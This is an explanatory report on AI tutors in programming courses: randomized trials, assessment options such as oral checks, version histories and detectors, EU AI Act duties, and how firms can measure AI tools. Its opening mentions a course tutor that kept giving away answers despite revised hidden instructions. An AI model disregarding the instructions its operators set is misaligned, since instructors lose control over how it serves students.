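AI tutors do not always follow their hidden instructions. In a trial at 19 universities, one instructor changed a tutor's instructions several times, but it kept giving away details and answering questions meant for class discussion. Instructors should test the tutor before term with real questions from previous years, including some that simply demand the answer.

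Students can also use AI tools other than the ones they are given. One instructor interviewed by Lau and colleagues built a course chatbot, but students found it less helpful than commercial tools and used those instead. Another gave a class of 450 a chatbot that explained ideas without writing code. That term, a third of the class scored zero on a test that asked them to write a short Python function. The chatbot may not have contributed to this result, since students could use any other tool at home. The instructor had hundreds of conversation logs that might have helped explain the scores, but no time to analyse them.

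### Trials of AI tutors

The case for holding back solutions rests largely on an early trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics classes in Turkey, published in 2025. Some students practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that answered freely, and others with a version that gave hints written by teachers. Students with the unrestricted chatbot later scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than students who had practised without a chatbot. The version with hints largely avoided this harm. The result helped to persuade universities that they needed their own AI tutors, although it came from school mathematics and a model now several generations old.

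Later results do not consistently favour restrictions. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for a paid test with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor available throughout, or with an AI tutor available only after they had done some reading. Access to a tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first. The study restricted when students could use the tutor, so it did not directly test withholding solutions, but it suggests that making AI harder to use does not automatically help people learn.

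Evidence from programming courses is thin. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined ten studies with 1,069 participants and found an average gain in exam performance of 0.14 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Three of the studies let the AI group keep using AI in the exam, which made a large difference to the results, so the average mixes what students had learned with what the AI could do for them. Only six of the studies were of university students. *Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course* (2024) reports no significant difference in final exam grades between students who had AI tutors and the previous year's class, but the two classes may have differed in other ways.

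### The Maryland trial

The University of Maryland built an AI assistant, and its provost asked the education researcher Jing Liu to study it before the university offered it to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). In autumn 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their course pages, in a trial that included 2,379 undergraduates and courses in many subjects (2026, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*).

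Where the two groups taught sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in the sections with the assistant. Across all courses the gap was 0.29, with weaker evidence. Participation in online quizzes, discussions and assignments was also 0.90 standard deviations lower among students with access. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to university as for others.

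These numbers are weaker evidence against AI tutors than they look, because most students never used the assistant and it seldom worked as a tutor. Instructors could choose between a mode that gave direct answers and one that guided students towards them. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026), an education professor points out that the direct-answer mode was the default and that only two instructors ended the term with the guiding mode on. Liu and colleagues found that about 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

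Bartanen mainly objects that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and roughly 40% of those used it in only one session. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, the gap of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses would mean that they lost almost two standard deviations on average. A loss that large would move an average student to about the bottom 3% of the class, which is hard to believe when so many of the users tried the assistant only once.

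Something else probably explains at least part of the gap. With only 15 instructors on each side, a few strict markers in one group could have lowered its grades. Access might also have affected students who never opened the assistant. They may have taken an official AI tool as permission to use ChatGPT for everything else, or their instructors may have changed how they taught. Liu and colleagues say the results should be interpreted in light of the wider use of AI at the university. The trial is a good reason not to expect gains from simply providing an assistant, but it is weak evidence about a programming tutor that withholds solutions.

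Low use is a common problem. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where the AI tutor Khanmigo coached students in mathematics instead of giving answers. The gains were small, at 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and similar to those from the same practice website without the tutor. AI can teach well when students use it. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate study, to AI tutors, human tutors or no tutoring. Learning gains with AI and human tutors were equivalent to within a quarter of a standard deviation.

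An AI tutor may need to set problems for students as well as answer their questions. The Hechinger Report describes a University of Pennsylvania study of an AI tutor for Python in which students practised longer when the system chose problems to suit them. Instructors could also build the tutor into a weekly exercise, so that students start using it well before the exam.

### AI as a tutor or as a writer

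Students in most courses will keep using ordinary chatbots, whatever the university provides. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested what students learn with them. They brought 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College into a supervised computer room. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half could use any AI tool, and the rest only ordinary resources such as websites. Everyone then took a short test and came back about a week later for another test and essay, all without AI.

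On the first test, students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), though the evidence for this gap is weaker. The first gain may be somewhat inflated because students with AI access broke the test rules more often. When the researchers excluded everyone who admitted breaking the rules, the first gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. They found no rule-breaking in the second session.

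Contractor and Reyes read the ChatGPT logs and sorted users by what they asked for. About 61% used it mainly as a tutor, for example to explain a concept. Another 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. Those who had it write for them submitted better essays than the students without AI, but did no better a week later, when they had to write alone. Students who used it as a tutor or in both ways still scored higher on the second test than those without AI.

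The experiment assigned access to AI at random, but students chose how to use it. The group that had AI do the work was also very small, probably fewer than ten people. The pattern fits Shen and Tamkin's results with programmers, but neither experiment can show that telling students to use AI as a tutor would produce the same benefit.

All students in the Middlebury experiment had the same time limit, and both groups spent about the same time learning. AI users spent a little less of that time writing and a little more reading and searching. Students at home can spend the time AI saves on things other than studying, so instructors who want similar benefits may have to make students spend it on the subject, for instance by having them compare two working solutions in class.

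The logs also showed that 29% of students with access had asked ChatGPT to draft text, but only 17% later reported doing so, even though the experiment allowed it and the college would not punish them. Universities that ask students how they use AI, or rely on them to disclose it, should expect some to leave out the less respectable uses.

### What instructors need

The most encouraging trial gave instructors a much larger part in designing the tools. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, asked instructors to propose an AI tool for their own course, then randomly assigned classes to use their tool immediately or wait at least a term. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes on subjects such as statistics, data analysis and machine learning. Some tools asked students about their reasoning, some produced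 practice problems, and some played a client for students to interview.

Students in classes with these tools scored about 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations higher on supervised exams without AI, after the researchers adjusted for the same classes' results in earlier years. The true effect could be much smaller, since the range of plausible values starts just above zero. After the trial had begun, the researchers made the sensible decision to exclude ten sets of class results because the exams could not reliably keep AI out. They found no change in students' engagement or satisfaction, and the trial was too small to show which kinds of tool worked best.

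The instructors had more help than most universities provide. They could attend video meetings every two months and two in-person workshops, where colleagues demonstrated what they had built. They also had a tutorial, sample instructions for AI tools, and a secure platform for setting up a tutor without programming. Instructors at Maryland got directions for turning on the assistant, some articles and videos, suggested talking points and a weekly e-mail about use. The difference in support may partly explain the difference in results, but neither trial tested this. In Li and colleagues' trial, the instructors who had to wait received the same help as the others.

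Even with this support, one instructor could not make the planned tool accurate enough in the time available and never gave it to students. Li and colleagues left this class out of their main analysis, but analyses that included it gave similar results. Departments that build their own tutors can expect some to fail in the same way.

In the survey by Lau and colleagues, 53% of computing instructors said that they lacked the funding, training and tools to use AI effectively in their teaching. The share was 62% at US institutions that serve mainly minority students and 43% elsewhere. Instructors at the minority-serving institutions were also more likely to teach three or more courses a term. Of all respondents, 38% agreed that they had enough time to learn about AI and bring it into their courses. Asked what would most help reluctant colleagues, respondents most often chose training and support,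 followed by evidence of AI's effects.

The 13 instructors interviewed each taught no more than two courses a term. All had changed their courses, but none had received a lighter teaching load, extra staff or extra pay for this work. Two who built their own AI systems said they could do so only with funding to hire software engineers and doctoral students. Few knew what instructors at other universities were trying.

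These accounts suggest that departments should share the work. One instructor with a reduced teaching load could maintain a tutor for all first-year programming courses, test it before each term and read a sample of conversations every week. Colleagues would only have to supply their course materials and report bad answers. They would have less control than the instructors in Li and colleagues' trial, so they should be able to adjust how much help the tutor gives in each exercise.

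### Equal access to tools

Providing a tool also helps students who can't pay for one. Two of the instructors Lau and colleagues interviewed taught at universities that had agreements with AI companies to give students free access to the latest models. Two others had paid for AI tools with their own money, and a course shouldn't depend on instructors doing that.

The University of South Carolina Upstate gives students ChatGPT accounts through their normal university login, according to its *AI Spark Tips the New World of AI Tutoring*. Students can type a request to turn on Study Mode, in which ChatGPT coaches them step by step instead of giving complete answers. This gives everyone the same model and takes instructors almost no time. But students have to choose Study Mode themselves, and those most tempted to have ChatGPT do their homework may be the least likely to choose it.

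Students with equal access do not necessarily benefit equally. At Maryland, students with the weakest school grades were generally more likely to try the assistant, and the estimated losses were largest among first-generation students. Li and colleagues gave everyone in a course the same access, including students who did not want to share their data for research, which is a sensible rule for any university trial.

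Coding agents make equal access harder to provide because a single task can use far more computing than a long chat. In a project course, a student on a free plan might reach the usage limit on the first evening, while a classmate with an expensive subscription keeps an agent working all week. The department could give each team the same usage allowance and let teams request more if they explain why they need it. Some students will still use private subscriptions, so the instructor should set a project that a team can finish within the allowance.

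## Assessing programming skill when students have AI

A university can supply good AI tools, teach students to use them well, and still not know which students can program. Instructors of large courses have usually graded weekly programs with automatic tests, but the scores may now reflect an AI agent's ability rather than the student's.

*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) studied an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel that let students use AI. On one exercise, 99.4% of the programs scored at least 90 out of 100 on the automatic tests. When the same 162 students answered questions about their own programs, their scores ranged from 15 to 93.

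This gap existed before ChatGPT. Sarne and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the tests struggled to explain them. *Plagiarism in the Age of Generative AI* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that signs of copying became more common in a large introductory course as ChatGPT spread, and that students seemed to move from homework-help websites such as Chegg to ChatGPT. Students who appeared to copy more did worse in the final exam, and the drop in marks for a given amount of copying was about the same before and after ChatGPT.

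Instructors have several other ways to assess students. The table estimates staff hours for a class of 300, not counting the time to write questions.

| Format | What it measures | How it fails | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised exam on paper | What students can write, read and repair alone | Nerves affect results, and long design work doesn't fit | About 85 |
| Supervised exam on a locked computer, marked automatically | The same, and students can run their code | Students may get around the lock | About 10 |
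| Ten-minute oral check | Whether students understand the code they submitted | Examiners differ, and students can rehearse | 50 to 86 |
| Version history | How the code developed | Sudden changes can be innocent, and agents can work in small steps | About 24, before any misconduct case |
| Large team project with AI allowed | Whether students can plan, divide and check work | Good results can hide weak understanding | About 75 |
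| Detection software | How closely code resembles a model's | It flags honest students | Few, until students dispute the results |

The exam figures are based on ten hours of invigilation and 15 minutes to mark each paper script, and the project figure on an hour for each of 75 teams. These inputs are invented but plausible. The figures for oral checks and version history come from courses described below.

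### What instructors are protecting

Gu and Santo interviewed 13 computer science instructors at nine US institutions. The instructors said that students learn less when they use AI to skip practice, and that they can no longer tell which students have learned. They had noticed more ways in which AI harms learning than assessment, but most of their policies protect assessment, which they can control more directly.

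Nine of the 13 had adopted paper exams in some form. Several gave exams more weight, and one now fails any student who scores below 50% on the combined exams, regardless of their homework grades. Another barred students from using programming language features the class had not covered, and half the class lost marks on the first assignment for using the same prohibited function. Many of those students had probably used AI, but anyone who learned the function from a book would lose marks too.

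Such policies give instructors marks they can trust, but a student who relies on AI all term and then fails the final exam learns too late that they needed to study differently. Policing AI use is also slow. One instructor replayed students' work line by line, sometimes for hours, and managed to report only a quarter of the cases.

It also strains relations between instructors and students. One instructor suspected that some students had stopped coming for help because they were ashamed of using AI and afraid of being found out. Others said they wanted to guide students rather than police them.

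Gu and Santo recommend explaining the reasons for AI rules, demonstrating good uses in class and giving frequent low-stakes tests. One interviewee lets students go over a failed test with staff and retake it a week later. The study has no data on students' results, so it can't show whether students learn more this way.

### The case for supervised examinations

Supervised exams help students more than this criticism suggests. They protect honest students from classmates who have an AI agent do their homework, and they give students a reason to use AI in ways that prepare them for the exam. This incentive is stronger when exams count for much of the mark, such as the 65% in one interviewee's data structures course. If the first test comes early in the term, students who have learned little still have time to change how they study.

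Supervision also seems to prevent students from using AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared how long students spent on mathematics problems that AI handles easily and on graph problems that it handles less well. After ChatGPT's release, time spent on the mathematics problems fell by 11.6% relative to the graph problems in unsupervised assessments, but the gap did not change in supervised ones.

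The number of take-home final exams scheduled at Princeton fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later, according to *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026). The drop suggests that many instructors lost confidence in take-home exams, but it doesn't show whether students learned more from the replacements.

Supervised exams need preparation. An instructor interviewed by Gu and Santo said students should practise on paper three to five times before a paper final, and another provides a reference sheet because the exam tests problem-solving, not memory. Laptops make exams more like real programming, but one instructor caught students using ChatGPT on them during supervised quizzes. A locked testing room prevents this better than asking students to close their browsers.

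Anxiety is harder to remove. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online workshop for about 70 computing educators, where participants suggested retakes and open-book questions. The report is based on teachers' experience, not measurements, but its examples are recent. One participant runs four 50-minute exams in a testing centre and lets students choose their times. Scores fell by five points from one semester to the next, and the participant suspects students were doing their homework with AI.

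Although a two-hour exam can't show whether a student can design a system over three weeks, it can test some skills in using AI. Xiao and colleagues, for example, had students write prompts on paper. For a first programming course, where students must learn to write small programs themselves, no other format provides such direct evidence at a similar cost.

### Asking students to explain their code

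Oral checks allow courses to keep take-home assignments. Kannam, Yang and colleagues (2024) used them for two terms in a large data programming course, interviewing students about programs they had written at home. Ohmann and Novak (2025), in *A Multi-Institutional Assessment of Oral Exams in Software Courses*, found oral exams practical for classes of about 20. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reports that in larger courses, examiners' hours grow with enrolment and examiners need a script to stay consistent. It also cites evidence that students' stress falls after the first exam.

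The most useful before-and-after comparison is *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026), which describes an introductory course at Utah State University that dropped its ban on AI in autumn 2025. Each week, its 96 students had to explain their programs in a 15-minute interview, usually with one of 11 teaching assistants. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment mark, and the interviews took about 24 hours a week in total.

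The course's two supervised exams were identical to those of 2023 and 2024. Average scores on the first were about two points higher than in either earlier year. On the second, they were almost the same as in 2023 and slightly higher than in 2024. Chance could explain all these differences. The scores support only the conclusion that lifting the ban, with interviews in place, did no visible harm, although Fowles and colleagues interpret the rise in their introduction as a sign of better understanding.

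The course also moved lectures to video and used class time for exercises. The exams used multiple-choice and drag-and-drop questions, so they did not test whether students could write a program from scratch. AI use may have been common even before the change. In 2024, when the course banned AI, 61% of the characters in students' assignments came from pasting or accepted suggestions, compared with 68% in 2025.

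Most Utah students wanted to keep the interviews. But of the 92 who said what they disliked, 31 complained that some assistants marked more harshly or asked harder questions than others, and one described an interview that lasted an hour and twenty minutes. Students who missed an interview originally got zero for the whole assignment, but they can now earn up to 30%.

Even well-run oral checks give noisy results. Sarne and colleagues cite a course in which 628 students each had two five-minute oral exams, which took 21 staff about 180 hours in total. The correlation between a student's two scores was only 0.34, where 1 means that both exams rank students identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Some of the difference between the scores may reflect real changes in what students knew, but a single short conversation is a poor basis for a large share of a grade.

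Bar-Ilan used an AI examiner. Students sat alone at a locked-down computer and had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions about specific lines of their programs. Other AI agents then graded the transcript and the code. A teaching assistant spent about 80 hours building the system and 40 running it, while human examiners would have needed about 146 hours for all 546 sittings. The AI models cost at most $1.37 per sitting.

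The oral scores correlated at 0.42 with students' average grades across their degrees, while scores for the quality of the same code showed almost no correlation. This suggests that the conversation measured something about the student that the code did not. But no human examined the same students for comparison, and students who wrote longer answers tended to score higher. All five appeals against oral marks succeeded. The AI code reviewer also wrongly took marks off 148 of 216 programs for a fault in a file supplied by staff.

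Small classes have less need for such a system. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) estimates that one person would have needed 13 to 19 hours to interview its classes of 36 and 37 students, which an instructor could probably manage.

*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes an instructor who removes all comments from submitted code before oral checks so that students can't read out the AI's explanations. Students can still rehearse by pasting the stripped code into an agent the night before. The instructor argues that a student who practises until they can answer unpredictable questions has learned what the course intended.

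Asking students to explain their code in conversation tests whether they understand it, but not whether they can write it. Participants in the workshop described students who had studied AI-written programs carefully enough to explain them but could not have produced them. Asking students to make a small change to the program during the conversation helps test whether they can write code.

### Version history as evidence of process

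A version history shows whether a student built a program gradually or added it all at once. *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks these histories in a C programming course at Purdue University, where a server saves a copy of students' code each time they compile it. The software looks for language features that the course hasn't taught, comments that name an LLM, and bursts of at least 30 new lines added at 15 or more lines a minute. It then ranks students for staff to review.

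In spring 2026, three staff members each spent about eight hours on the histories of at least 300 students. They found strong evidence of AI use for 267 (45.7%) of the 584 students who took the first midterm. These students averaged 61.9% in the supervised exams, compared with 73.5% for the others. Students with one suspicious assignment averaged 69.4%, and those with eight or more averaged 54.4%.

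AI use may have caused part of the gap, but students who were already struggling may also have been more likely to use AI. Racovan and colleagues have no independent record of who used AI. As a partial check, they ran Argus on older classes, and the average score rose from 1.1 in 2020 to 11.9 in 2026. Staff found innocent explanations for four of the 150 students with the highest scores in 2026, such as text copied from the assignment or earlier programming experience.

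If each of the 267 cases then took an hour of meetings and paperwork, staff would spend another 267 hours on top of those 24. Students who know how the check works can also try to avoid detection by typing out an agent's code by hand or asking the agent to build the program in small steps. A suspicious history is therefore a better reason to talk to a student than to accuse them.

### Larger projects with AI allowed

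An instructor can also set a project too large for students to finish alone and expect them to use AI. One workshop participant gave students half of a commercial system that about a hundred programmers had taken a year to build. Students had to divide the work into parts before an agent could do any of them well, and they spent ten minutes of each class negotiating what to leave out. The instructor realised during the workshop that the course had been teaching students to break down problems.

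In a systems programming course with 700 students, another instructor graded a written explanation and a short video instead of the code. About half the class did work that was at least as hard as a normal final assignment. But more students failed the supervised tests, and when the instructor later read the code, much of it was poor and did not meet the requirements. Marking took an enormous amount of time, mostly because teaching assistants needed coaching.

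A large team project measures planning and judgement, but the team's success is weak evidence of each member's skill. Logs of AI conversations and written reflections add limited evidence, since an AI can write those too. Large projects therefore suit later courses, alongside a supervised test or an oral check of each student.

### Detection software

AI detectors use patterns such as how predictable each word is to estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Code offers fewer clues than an essay because programming languages and style rules leave fewer ways to write the same thing. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) summarises a test of eight public detectors on 124 student submissions from before ChatGPT and 40 that ChatGPT had generated. Accuracy fell significantly on code, text in other languages and paraphrased text. Racovan and colleagues cite another study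 in which detectors were right about code roughly half the time.

Detectors trained on one course's unchanged assignments and on code from particular models are much more accurate within that course, but that accuracy may not last when the assignments or models change. Software that compares students' programs with one another can find suspicious similarity between the programs of two students who never met but asked the same model.

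There is also no simple way for an accused student to prove innocence or for the university to prove guilt. In an ordinary copying case, staff can compare two programs side by side, but *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) points out that AI-written code has no public original to compare with.

Suppose 60 of 300 students use AI against the rules, and a detector catches 70% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 42 students who broke the rules and 12 who didn't, so more than a fifth of those flagged would be innocent. If the errors were independent, an honest student would have about a 40% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once over ten assignments.

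Ho and colleagues report that the British Columbia Institute of Technology stopped using Turnitin's AI detection in 2023 and the University of Waterloo did so in 2025. Of the 14 Canadian research universities in their study, seven discourage or do not support AI detectors and the other seven do not mention them. Three of the 13 polytechnics allow them with caution. In a programming course, a detector's score should not count as evidence of misconduct.

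### The EU's rules on grading and monitoring

Universities in the European Union also have to consider the AI Act, which classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate what students have learned or monitor students for forbidden behaviour during tests. This would include an AI examiner like Bar-Ilan's and AI software that flags suspicious movements in an exam. An ordinary set of tests that runs a program and checks its output would not be high-risk, because it only follows rules that people wrote.

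The Act exempts some systems that do a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile individuals. It is less clear whether detectors count as high-risk, because the monitoring rule refers to tests, not homework. If a detector's result affects a student's mark, a university would be wise to treat the detector as high-risk.

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. The university must put competent people in charge of the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell students when it is used to help make decisions about them. Public universities must also assess the system's effects on people's rights before first using it. A department that builds its own AI grader takes on the supplier's duties as well.

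The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus would delay them, and in spring 2026 both Parliament and the Council backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as grading. On that timetable, the duties do not yet apply in December 2026. Without the amendment they already would, so the current text is worth checking, as with the literacy duty.

Since 2 February 2025, universities have been banned from using AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers exam software that judges from a student's face whether they are nervous, regardless of any changes to the other dates.

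### Ten minutes for each of 300 students

If an instructor has each of 300 students explain their program for ten minutes, the conversations alone will take 50 hours, and the whole process will take longer. In the course with 628 students, the conversations took about 105 hours, but the exams took 180 hours in total. At the same ratio, 300 ten-minute checks would take about 86 hours. Rooms can also be a problem. HERDSA's *Interactive orals at scale* reports that organisers had to book rooms for three weeks to give 230 students ten minutes each.

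In a class of 300, checking one student in five takes 10 hours of conversation instead of 50, or about 17 hours instead of 86 including organising time. If 60 of the 300 can't explain their code, a perfect check of the sample would find about 12 of them and miss 48. The sample would still give a rough estimate for the whole class. If 20% of the students checked couldn't explain their code, the true share would probably be between 11% and 29%.

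The loss is smaller if the instructor repeats the check over several assignments.

| Plan for five assignments | Hours of conversation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check everyone each time | 250 | Few courses have the staff |
| Draw one in five at random each time | 50 | About 98 students never have a check |
| Check a different fifth each time | 50 | Students know they are safe after their turn |
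| Check a different fifth, and from the second assignment also redraw ten students already checked | 57 | Some students have more checks than others |

The last plan is probably the best value because every student is checked at least once and none can rule out another check. No trial has tested whether this changes how students work.

Since some students would have two checks and others one, the checks should not add marks. The sample rule for beginners would work here too. It withholds marks from a student who can't explain a program until the student has gone through it with a tutor.

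Every examiner should follow the same script to keep the checks consistent. They could spend three minutes on two parts of the code of their choice, four on a small change, and the remaining three greeting the student and writing notes. Students who find speaking difficult could type their answers in the same room, as everyone did at Bar-Ilan.

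## Measuring whether a measure worked

Researchers have tested only a few of the policies, courses and review rules now in use, and a trial at a clothing retailer is weak evidence about a team that writes payment software. An organisation can run its own test by writing down the change it wants, choosing an outcome, recording a baseline, introducing the measure in some teams or course sections before others, and comparing the two groups.

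Suppose a company has 200 developers in 20 teams of ten. It has designed a half-day workshop on checking code written by agents and wants to know whether the workshop is worth the time.

### From an aim to an outcome

An aim such as "use AI responsibly" is too vague to test because almost any result would fit it. The company could instead aim for developers to find more of the faults in agent-written code three months after the workshop. A senior engineer from outside the 20 teams could then plant faults in four short programs and give each developer 45 minutes to find them. The test is hard to game if the trainers never see the programs and the marker doesn't know who attended.

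The company should add an outcome from ordinary work, such as the share of merged changes that someone had to repair or undo within 30 days. It should also track something the workshop might make worse, such as the hours developers spend on review.

| Measure | Easy to record, but weak | Harder to game |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Staff who clicked to confirm they had read it | Staff who sort ten realistic cases correctly in an unannounced quiz |
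| Approved tool | Licences issued | Tool that staff last used for work, from an anonymous survey |
| Workshop | Attendance and satisfaction | Planted faults found |
| Review rule | Number of comments | Merged changes that needed repair within 30 days |
| Course rule or AI tutor | Homework marks | Supervised exam without AI |

Counts of activity, such as token counts, can mislead even when nobody is trying to game them. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms and found that coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% and lines of code by 30%. The number of tasks the firms finished did not clearly rise, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A company that judged its agents by pull requests alone would have overestimated their benefit.

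Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa calculates that researchers' output more than doubled, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

Some outcomes have little room to improve. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied 297 developers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026 because of a US export control directive. Most switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a leading coding benchmark. The share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, a difference that chance could explain. But these developers were already merging more than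 90% of their pull requests. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers had merged 95% themselves, so a merge shows mainly that the developer was satisfied with the work.

Hua also counted the pull requests developers merged each week, a measure with no upper limit, and found no clear rise after upgrades to newer models. The ceiling is therefore not the whole explanation. Hua suggests that developers mostly give the models tasks that older ones could already do.

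The company should choose its main outcome before it sees any results. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. If a workshop has no effect and the company checks 20 unrelated measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

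### Why people's own estimates mislead

The quickest way to evaluate a workshop is to ask people whether it helped. The best evidence against relying on their answers comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one.

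Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Before they started, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

The measured times also came from the developers, who reported how long they had worked on each task. They could report this fairly well because it had happened, whereas they could only guess how long the same task would have taken without AI. A company can therefore ask developers how many hours they spent on review last week, but should be wary of asking how many hours a tool or workshop saved them.

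The trial is a poor guide to current tools. Developers mainly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they knew their projects unusually well. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part before (plausible range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new recruits (plausible range 15% less to 9% more).

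METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because newer tools had made the experiment harder to run. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also struggled to say how long a task had taken.

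METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task and an AI model. The study randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get the result the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used only one task, chosen by the researchers, so it doesn't conflict with Hua's finding about everyday work. Its design suits a company testing a workshop, because both groups keep their AI tools and nobody has a reason to refuse.

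Surveys can be more informative if they ask about speed and value separately, as METR (2026) did with 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour when it would once have taken a week, although the project hardly needs one. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

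Records of AI use can also overstate the time saved, because people choose which tasks to give to agents and may choose those that agents do quickly. METR (2026) estimated from the coding-agent transcripts of seven of its staff that they completed AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, and treated these figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain.

Questionnaires can also hide a bad result. Wittig and colleagues give the example of asking developers whether they agree that an AI tool improves their productivity. Someone who disagrees may mean either that it made no difference or that it made them slower. A better question offers answers from "much slower" to "much faster", with "no difference" in the middle.

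### What a survey of volunteers can establish

*Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (Mersch, Johns and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of Claude Code at Siemens. It ran from November 2025 to March 2026 with 500 volunteers on about 20 software projects, and the volunteers received six anonymous surveys. About 89% of respondents said the tool contributed moderately or significantly to their efficiency, and 92% were satisfied with it, but only 51% had high trust in its output.

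The six surveys of 500 volunteers brought in 405 responses out of a possible 3,000, a response rate of about 14%, or about 68 people per survey. Because the surveys were anonymous, nobody can tell whether the same people kept answering or whether volunteers who had given up on the tool stopped answering.

The results are still useful for deciding what to improve. Respondents used Claude Code most often to write code (90%) and restructure it (72%). About 73% of the feedback on its understanding of large code bases was positive, compared with 59% of the feedback on its restructuring. Enthusiasm probably raised both figures, so the gap between them is more informative than either figure alone. Respondents also complained about renewing security tokens by hand every day, which Siemens could fix without a trial.

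The study cannot show how much time the tool saved, or whether colleagues who did not volunteer would benefit. Mersch and colleagues write that developing AI literacy "measurably improved outcomes" across their three case studies, but Siemens did not compare trained and untrained staff. Any percentage saving on coding would also be smaller as a share of the whole project. According to Mersch and colleagues, code-related tasks take 30% to 40% of project time, so a tool that halved the time spent on them would save 15% to 20% overall.

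Siemens could have learned much more from the same 500 volunteers by choosing at random which projects got licences first. If ten projects had received licences in November and ten in February, it could have compared the two groups' finished work and repairs in January.

### A baseline and a later start

The company with the workshop should give everyone a fault-finding test in June and collect three months of repair figures. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether a team with few repairs in December improved or was always careful. Shore (2026) adds in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* that features, bugs and story points (teams' own estimates of effort) have no standard size, so counting them is a poor way to compare teams' speed. Comparing each team's change over time partly avoids this problem.

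The company then draws lots to decide which ten teams attend the workshop in September and which ten attend in January, after everyone has taken a second test in December. This is fairer than asking for volunteers, who are probably keener on the subject already. Whole teams should attend together, because a trained developer will show colleagues what they learned, and comparing teammates would then understate the effect.

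In December, the company compares everyone in the ten early teams with everyone in the ten late ones, including those who missed the workshop. People who miss it may be the busiest or the least interested, so leaving them out would make the workshop look better than it is.

The late teams also show changes unrelated to the workshop. Hua mentions a quality problem in Claude Code from 16 to 20 April 2026, which could have made a workshop held on 15 April look harmful in a simple before-and-after comparison.

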